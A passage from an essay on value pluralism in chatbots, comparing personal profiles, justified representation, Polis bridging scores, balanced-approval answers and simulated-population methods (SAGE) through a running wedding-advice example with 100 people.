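Critics also fear that people with their own chatbots will hear only their own opinions and lose a common basis for debate. A shared model can reduce variety too, by making everyone sound alike. Gârbacea proposes that personalized systems satisfy preferences only within limits that guarantee some diversity of views. She adds that many people don't want to hear only views like their own, and that their profiles can record this. But this doesn't help people who don't want variety, and a chatbot that makes someone very comfortable with their present values may remove their reasons to reconsider them.

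### Values that people can hold only together

Some of the things people value most need other people to take part. Certain Jewish prayers require ten adults, and a profile recording that a man wants to say them doesn't give him the nine others he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the public use of a language and the collective expression of a faith among the rights that people have claimed for groups rather than for their individual members. Kymlicka's cases of settlement, boundaries and official languages show how a minority can lose such things while every member keeps all their individual rights.

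Serving each individual faithfully can even make the problem worse. Suppose 30 people speak a small language, and a chatbot answers better in the majority language. Each speaker who uses the small language loses 3 units of convenience but adds 0.2 units of benefit for each of the 30, by keeping the language in use and giving the next model more text to learn from. If everyone uses it, each person gains 6 units and loses 3, for a net gain of 3. But a speaker who switches to the majority language gains 3 units of convenience and loses only 0.2 units of benefit. A chatbot that advises each speaker on what is best for that person will recommend switching, and if all 30 follow the advice, each loses the net gain of 3.

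Better profiles would not solve this, because the calculation already assumes that the chatbot knows exactly how much each person values the language. Boileau similarly argues in a draft paper that nobody in a linguistic minority wants to bear the burden of maintaining the language alone. The same problem arises when a group wants to refrain from something. Parents may all prefer that no child in a class has a chatbot to do homework, yet each may give in if the other children have one.

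Individualists can reply that only the speakers' own interests are at stake. *Group rights and shared interests* describes a liberal view on which even a people's right to govern itself rests on the interests of individuals. This seems right about the language example, where all the benefit goes to individual people. But it only explains why the language matters, and the speakers still need a way to act together. They could, for example, sign a pledge that takes effect only if all 30 join. Each would then have a reason to sign, since one refusal would cancel the plan. A chatbot could help organise the pledge, but somebody has to propose it, and one person who doesn't care about the language could block it.

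This is a good argument for letting groups make some decisions jointly, but not for value blocs, because people who share a language don't necessarily share values.

### Decisions that are the same for everyone

Gârbacea's bounds have to apply to all users, so personal profiles cannot set them. Gârbacea wants open deliberation and a way to contest the results, but doesn't say how to count the participants' views.

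That omission matters because Gârbacea's own case against pooled preferences begins with a theorem about voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models, but draws the lesson that no way of combining different preferences is neutral. The same lesson applies to choosing the bounds. Personalisation leaves people fewer decisions to make together, but the remaining ones are often the most disputed.

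| Task | What a personal profile can settle |
|---|---|
| Tone, length and level of difficulty | Nearly everything |
| Advice about the user's own life | Which values to put first, if he can correct the profile |
| Advice that affects someone else | What matters to him, but not what he owes the other person |
| Whether a claim is true | Nothing |
| The first answer to a new user | Nothing, because the profile is still empty |
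| Keeping a language or a rite alive | Who would like to take part, but not whether enough others will |
| What the chatbot refuses to do | What each person would vote for, but not how to count the votes |

For the wedding question, a profile that the person can correct is better than a bloc label because it can also serve people who disagree with their bloc or don't belong to one. But if the developer is setting a rule for what the chatbot may say to anyone about such weddings, the profiles would show only that the 100 people disagree. The developer would still have to decide how much influence to give the 35 who prefer R.

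## Letting groups form anew for each question

One answer is to give the 35 a share because enough of them agree on this question, whatever bloc they are in. The theory behind this comes from research on elections that fill several seats at once. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) traces it to the philosopher Michael Dummett, who argued in 1984 that an elected committee should reflect the ballots. On this view, a share belongs to voters who turn out to want the same thing, not to groups named beforehand.

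### Justified representation

Suppose n people each approve some items on a list, and a designer has to choose k items from it. The items could be candidates, comments under a news story, or the statements from which a chatbot writes its default answer. A group has a claim to representation if it has at least n/k members, the number of people per chosen item, and they all approve the same item. Justified representation guarantees that at least one member of every such group approves an item the designer chose.

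Choosing the most popular items does not give this guarantee. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, describe 60 people who approve one set of ten items and 40 who approve a different set of ten. The ten most popular items all come from the first set, so the 40 get none of their choices, although their proportional share would be four of the ten places.

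Suppose the chatbot bases its default answer about the wedding on ten statements, chosen from a pool with plenty of statements for S (decide for yourself), R (follow the religious rule) and M (the mixed answer). Each of the 100 people approves only the statements for their own view. The threshold is ten people, and all three views reach it. But eight statements for S, one for R and one for M would satisfy justified representation, which only prevents a large group from being left out altogether.

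The proportional version is stronger. If a group is ℓ times the threshold and its members all approve at least ℓ of the same items, then at least ℓ of the chosen items must each have the approval of someone in the group. The 55 supporters of S are therefore guaranteed five places, the 35 supporters of R three, and the ten supporters of M one. S and R each have five supporters left over, so a tie-break decides the tenth place, and the guarantee holds either way. The D'Hondt method, which gave S six of the ten seats on the chatbot's rules panel, would give the tenth place to S.

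R's supporters in both blocs count together. With ten places this hardly affects the totals, since giving six places to bloc A's majority, three to bloc B's and one to the unaffiliated would leave S with six, R with three and M with one. With four places it matters a good deal, because the threshold is then 25 people. R's 35 supporters meet it together, but the 15 in bloc A and the 20 in bloc B would each fall short alone.

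The number of places is a choice that somebody makes, and it decides who has a claim.

| Places | People needed for one place | Guaranteed to S / R / M | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 34 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 / 3 / 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 11 / 7 / 2 | 0 |

Revel and colleagues tested the basic guarantee on Remesh comments about campus protests. Remesh is a platform where people write opinions and vote on each other's. There were ten questions and about 300 participants in each of two sessions. For each question, the researchers chose eight comments, with and without the guarantee. When they ranked comments by the number of people who approved, 18% of participants approved none of the eight. Adding the guarantee cut this to 5% and reduced the chosen comments' total approval by only about 5%.

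They also ranked comments by the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. This ranking was designed to bridge the three political groups, but it left out 15% of people. Adding the guarantee, which doesn't use political labels, reduced that to 4%. Most of the approvals were predictions, though, because each participant had voted on only a few comments.

In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared more rules on the same kind of data. On divisive questions, rules based on justified representation did best when they could choose only two or three opinions. When they could choose more, a rule that just looked for varied opinions sometimes left fewer people out. Hafid and colleagues also point out that a fair set can be repetitive. Five statements for S might all make the same argument.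 They would show the man with the wedding invitation how common the view is but give him little help in thinking about it.

### Polis and its clusters

Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan's government used when deciding how to regulate Uber, looks for statements that different groups can accept. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how it finds the groups. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Polis records these votes as +1, −1 and 0, replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, and reduces the results to a two-dimensional map where people who vote alike are close together. It then tries dividing the map into two to five clusters and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.

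Polis scores each statement by estimating how likely a member of each cluster is to agree with it, and multiplying the estimates:

score = the product, over all clusters, of (agree + 1)/(votes + 2).

The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody in a cluster has voted. Suppose two clusters have 90 and 10 people, and everyone votes. A statement with 60 supporters in the large cluster and 7 in the small one scores 61/92 × 8/12, or 0.44. A statement with 80 supporters in the large cluster and 2 in the small one scores 81/92 × 3/12, or 0.22. The first statement scores about twice as high, although it has 67 supporters and the second has 82.

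The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. If a small cluster unites against a statement, the score can stay low even if everyone else agrees. In the example, a statement that all 90 support and all ten oppose scores 0.08, while one that half of each cluster supports scores 0.25. The small cluster has a near-veto, much as a small group does under max-min.

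This protection depends on how Polis clusters people. If it put all 100 people in one cluster, the statement with 82 supporters would score 0.81 and the one with 67 would score 0.67, so the order would reverse. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary a lot with the clusters chosen. Polis also forms clusters from all the votes in a conversation, not separately for each statement. If a conversation covered weddings, schools and taxes, R's supporters might be scattered among clusters that mostly reflect a disagreement about taxes.

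This is the main complaint of Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*. Any single division of the participants can miss other important disagreements. They propose dividing people many times, once for each of the other statements, into those who approve it and those who do not. One of their measures works out, for each division,

4 × (share of all participants who approve the statement and are on one side) × (share who approve it and are on the other side),

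and averages the results. Suppose 40 of 100 people approve a statement about weddings. If 20 of them also approve a certain tax and 20 do not, that division contributes 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. If all 40 approve the tax, it contributes nothing. The average is higher when a statement's supporters disagree with each other about many other things, and no one has to say which disagreements are the important ones. In tests on real votes, the rankings were also much more stable than those of Polis when votes were missing.

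Some bridging scores can make a very rare opinion look representative. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. Each party is unanimous, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a few views that nobody else holds. Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so each view the two share gets 1% and each party's position gets zero. Polis mostly avoids this problem because it adds 1 to each group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes when calculating approval. Under its formula, a position that one whole party holds scores about 25 times as high as a view the two share.

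Both scores are higher for statements that people on different sides accept. This is useful for writing a common rule, but it can leave out a view that many people hold and most others reject, so neither score guarantees R's 35 supporters any representation.

### Maximum equal approval

A chatbot often has to give one answer to a political question that people on both sides will read. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate such answers, and released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO. The study covered 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, the researchers chose a "canonical question", such as whether abortion should be legal, and divided participants into two sides by their answers to it. A person could therefore be on the liberal side about guns and the conservative side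 about vouchers.

Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' average approval of answer y to request x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers first keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, P(x), which means that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. They then choose

y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

They call this the point of maximum equal approval. The frontier matters because both sides might dislike a bad answer equally. Grok's ordinary answers, for example, got almost the same approval from conservatives and liberals but were on the frontier for only one issue in 20, because other answers usually pleased both sides more.

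The researchers based their requests on real Reddit posts, some angry or slanted. Five models answered each request in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side's perspective in a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs.

| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
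| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than three. Each side's approval of it was about 0.06, or 8%, lower than for an answer written for that side. When the researchers asked whether the answer was fair, ratings were at most 2% lower.

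The averages don't show some large losses in approval. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26% of conservatives' approval, and on moving police funding to social services, it lost 14% of liberals' approval. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". The believer who thinks religious law is not a matter of choice might object in the same way to an answer that gives S a paragraph.

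The small average loss is still encouraging for a developer who has to write one default. But it may understate how attractive one-sided chatbots are, because each participant saw only one answer per issue. Nobody had to choose between a balanced chatbot and one that agreed with them, or use either for a month.

PARETO also supports forming groups issue by issue. When the researchers mapped participants' positions on all 20 issues, people divided mainly along liberal-conservative lines, but their opinions on the death penalty and labour unions had little relation to that divide. Fixed liberal and conservative groups would put many people on the wrong side of those two issues.

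Equal approval gives both sides the same weight whatever their size, so it is not proportional. If the sides in the wedding case were the 55 who prefer S and the 35 who prefer R, each supporter of R would have about 1.6 times the influence of a supporter of S. The rule is like Bosnia's House of Peoples in this respect, although here the sides last for only one question. Stray and colleagues defend equality partly because smaller groups often have less power, and say a designer who wants proportional approval could change the formula.

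In this version, the ten people who prefer M don't count as a side. Stray and colleagues recognise that a question can have more than two sides and suggest using a form of justified representation to find them. But a designer would still need to choose how many sides to look for. With two places, even R's 35 supporters fall short of the threshold of 50, and M's supporters aren't guaranteed representation until there are ten places.

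### Simulated people chosen for each request

A chatbot cannot run a survey every time someone asks for advice. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose that it question simulated people instead, a method called simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE. The model picks a population that suits the request, and the user may be able to change that choice. The model then asks simulations of individuals from that population what they think, combines their replies into one answer, and shows the user whom it consulted and how representative the answer is. SAGE aims to show people what others think without steering them to a conclusion.

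Questioning thousands of simulations for each request would be slow and expensive. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how to represent everyone by questioning only a few, perhaps ten. A small model first predicts roughly what each simulated person would say and places them all on a map, where people close together would tend to approve of each other's answers. A routing rule then chooses whom to question.

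Each of the n people on the map starts with a budget of 1, and each of the k places costs n/k. Circles grow around all the people at the same speed. As soon as the people inside a circle have n/k left between them, the person at its centre gets a place and those inside pay for it. The circles keep growing until all k places are filled. The system runs the computationally demanding simulations of the chosen people only after that.

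With our 100 people and ten places, each place requires 10 people. If everyone who shares a view is at the same point on the map, S immediately has enough supporters for five places, R for three and M for one. S and R then have 5 supporters each not yet counted towards a place, and M has none. The last place goes to the centre of the first circle that contains both groups of 5. If M lies between S and R on the map, that circle is centred on one of M's supporters, so the rule settles the tie by giving a second place to M, a compromise that both sides are fairly close to.

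Kraiczy and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies a stronger form of proportional justified representation, adapted to degrees of liking. If a group is large enough for ℓ places and all its members like a rejected answer at least a certain amount, then at least ℓ of the chosen answers must each be liked at least that much by someone in the group. By their formula, simulating a random sample of fewer than 20,000 people would be enough for ten answers to represent the whole world under a looser version of this guarantee.

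Modular pluralism consults a fixed set of community models, whatever the subject. It uses the same model trained on right-leaning news for questions about weddings, pensions and homework, whether or not right-leaning people agree about them. SAGE, by contrast, could question three supporters of R from different blocs about the wedding and a quite different mixture of people about pensions. It also needs only models of individuals, not a model that represents a whole community.

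In experiments on the campus protest data and on requests for personal advice from Reddit, the routing rule met the guarantee more often than choosing people at random or by ordinary clustering. It met the guarantee less often as the number of places rose from three to ten, probably because smaller groups then had a claim to a place and errors in the map mattered more. The guarantee also covers only the choice of whom to question. Kraiczy and colleagues leave how the chatbot should combine the replies for later work, so it could still give R's three replies only half a sentence.

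### When the simulations are wrong

The experiments compared the chosen replies with what all the simulations would have said, not with what the real people thought. If the simulations are inaccurate, the system can pass this test and still misrepresent people.

Suppose the simulator knows which bloc everyone is in and wrongly gives bloc A's 15 supporters of R the view of their bloc's majority. The simulated population then has 70 supporters of S, 20 of R and ten of M, who get seven, two and one of the ten places. R loses a place that its real supporters could have claimed. The dissenters in bloc A disappear, just as they would if the chatbot answered by bloc, yet the result passes every fairness check run on the simulations. This is a realistic worry because models often move a person's answers towards the centre of their group.

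Kraiczy and colleagues include such errors in their theory by measuring disagreement as an angle, where 0° means that an answer suits a person perfectly. Suppose everyone in a group is within β of some answer. If simulated replies are off by at most α and the map by at most η, the group gets its share of replies within β + 2α + 4η of one of its members. With β = 10° and invented errors of α = 15° and η = 5°, that limit is 60°, instead of the 10° it would be without errors. The guaranteed level of satisfaction then falls from 0.98 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. The researchers could measure the map's errors but not the simulations', because they didn't know what the real people would have preferred.

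A developer could check the simulations by asking some of the real people the same questions and comparing the answers. The comparison would need to include enough people who disagree with their group, because a simulator that only repeats each bloc's majority view would correctly predict the answers of 65 of the 90 bloc members in the wedding example.

### The lines that somebody still draws

Although no one has to list the groups in advance, someone still has to choose the population. If the man mentions his congregation and SAGE consults only bloc B, three people are enough to claim one of the ten places. R's 20 supporters can then claim six places and S's ten supporters three, whereas among all 100 people S could claim five and R three. Revel and colleagues face the same problem with online comments, where the population could be everyone on the platform or only those who saw the post.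 Letting the user see and change the population is a good safeguard.

The wording of a canonical question also divides people into groups. If a researcher asks whether the religious rule should affect what the man does, supporters of M and R would say yes, and the split would be 45 to 55. If the researcher instead asks whether he may join any part of the celebration, supporters of M would side with supporters of S, and the split would be 65 to 35. Both questions are reasonable and neither mentions a bloc, yet the ten supporters of M change sides depending on which one is asked.

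A group below the threshold is not guaranteed a place, however strongly its members feel. In one example from Kraiczy and colleagues, about 80% of the simulated people thought that pension managers should be allowed to consider ethics when they invest. There were four places, so a group needed 25% of the population to be guaranteed one, and the dissenters were too few. Random choice and ordinary clustering both gave places to dissenters, which left the majority with too few, so both methods failed the test.

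That result is correct if the four replies are meant to mirror the population. But it is less useful to someone who wants to know the arguments, since it omits M, which one person in five holds. Overton pluralism would suit such a reader better, because with a low enough minimum it would include M even if only five people in 100 held it.

### Minorities that lose every time

When there is only one place to fill, a group must include everyone to qualify. Justified representation therefore does not help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the chatbot must refuse a certain request. Suppose a company puts ten such rules to a vote of 100 people, and the same 35 lose each time. Each vote has treated everyone equally, and no one has used a group label, but the 35 have influenced none of the rules.

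One remedy is to treat the ten decisions as ten places, so that the 35 can decide three of them. In *Perpetual Voting*, Martin Lackner (2020) studied voting rules that take earlier decisions into account and can give more weight to people who have often lost. Such a rule requires a record of each person's votes but no group labels. It also assumes that decisions matter equally and that a win on one can make up for a loss on another. A believer might not accept three favourable rules about homework in return for one that stops the chatbot from explaining his religion.

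Revel and Pénigaud argue that tools like Polis or SAGE should not make binding decisions. In their view, a public has no single will for an algorithm to discover, because any picture of public opinion depends on who took part, how they answered and how someone combined the answers. They think such a picture can help people see where they agree and reconsider their own views, but that someone accountable should make the decision. This seems right for rules on what a chatbot refuses. The 35 would then have to persuade that person or body, and the method gives them no power to force a decision.

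Liberal consociation also lets R's supporters in both blocs combine, but there they form a party, which lasts beyond the vote. It can choose a leader, build a reputation, and support another party's budget in return for a concession on schools. The 35 people who agree about the wedding have no leader and may never learn who the others are, so they cannot make such a bargain. This is a loss for minorities with lasting needs. For example, the speakers of a small language need teachers and new text every year, but if they are only eight of 100 people, they have no guaranteed place in any decision with fewer than 13 places.

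On the other hand, people who vote for a party have to accept its whole programme. A supporter of R who wants higher taxes may find that the only religious party wants lower ones. When groups form anew for each question, voters don't face that choice, and no politician's career depends on keeping them divided.

Groups formed anew for each question can still become fixed if people see them often enough. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes how Polis shows participants which group they align with, to help them understand their own position and other people's. Someone placed in the same group in many conversations may begin to think of it as their side. A chatbot could avoid this by reporting how many people hold each view without telling users which group they are in.
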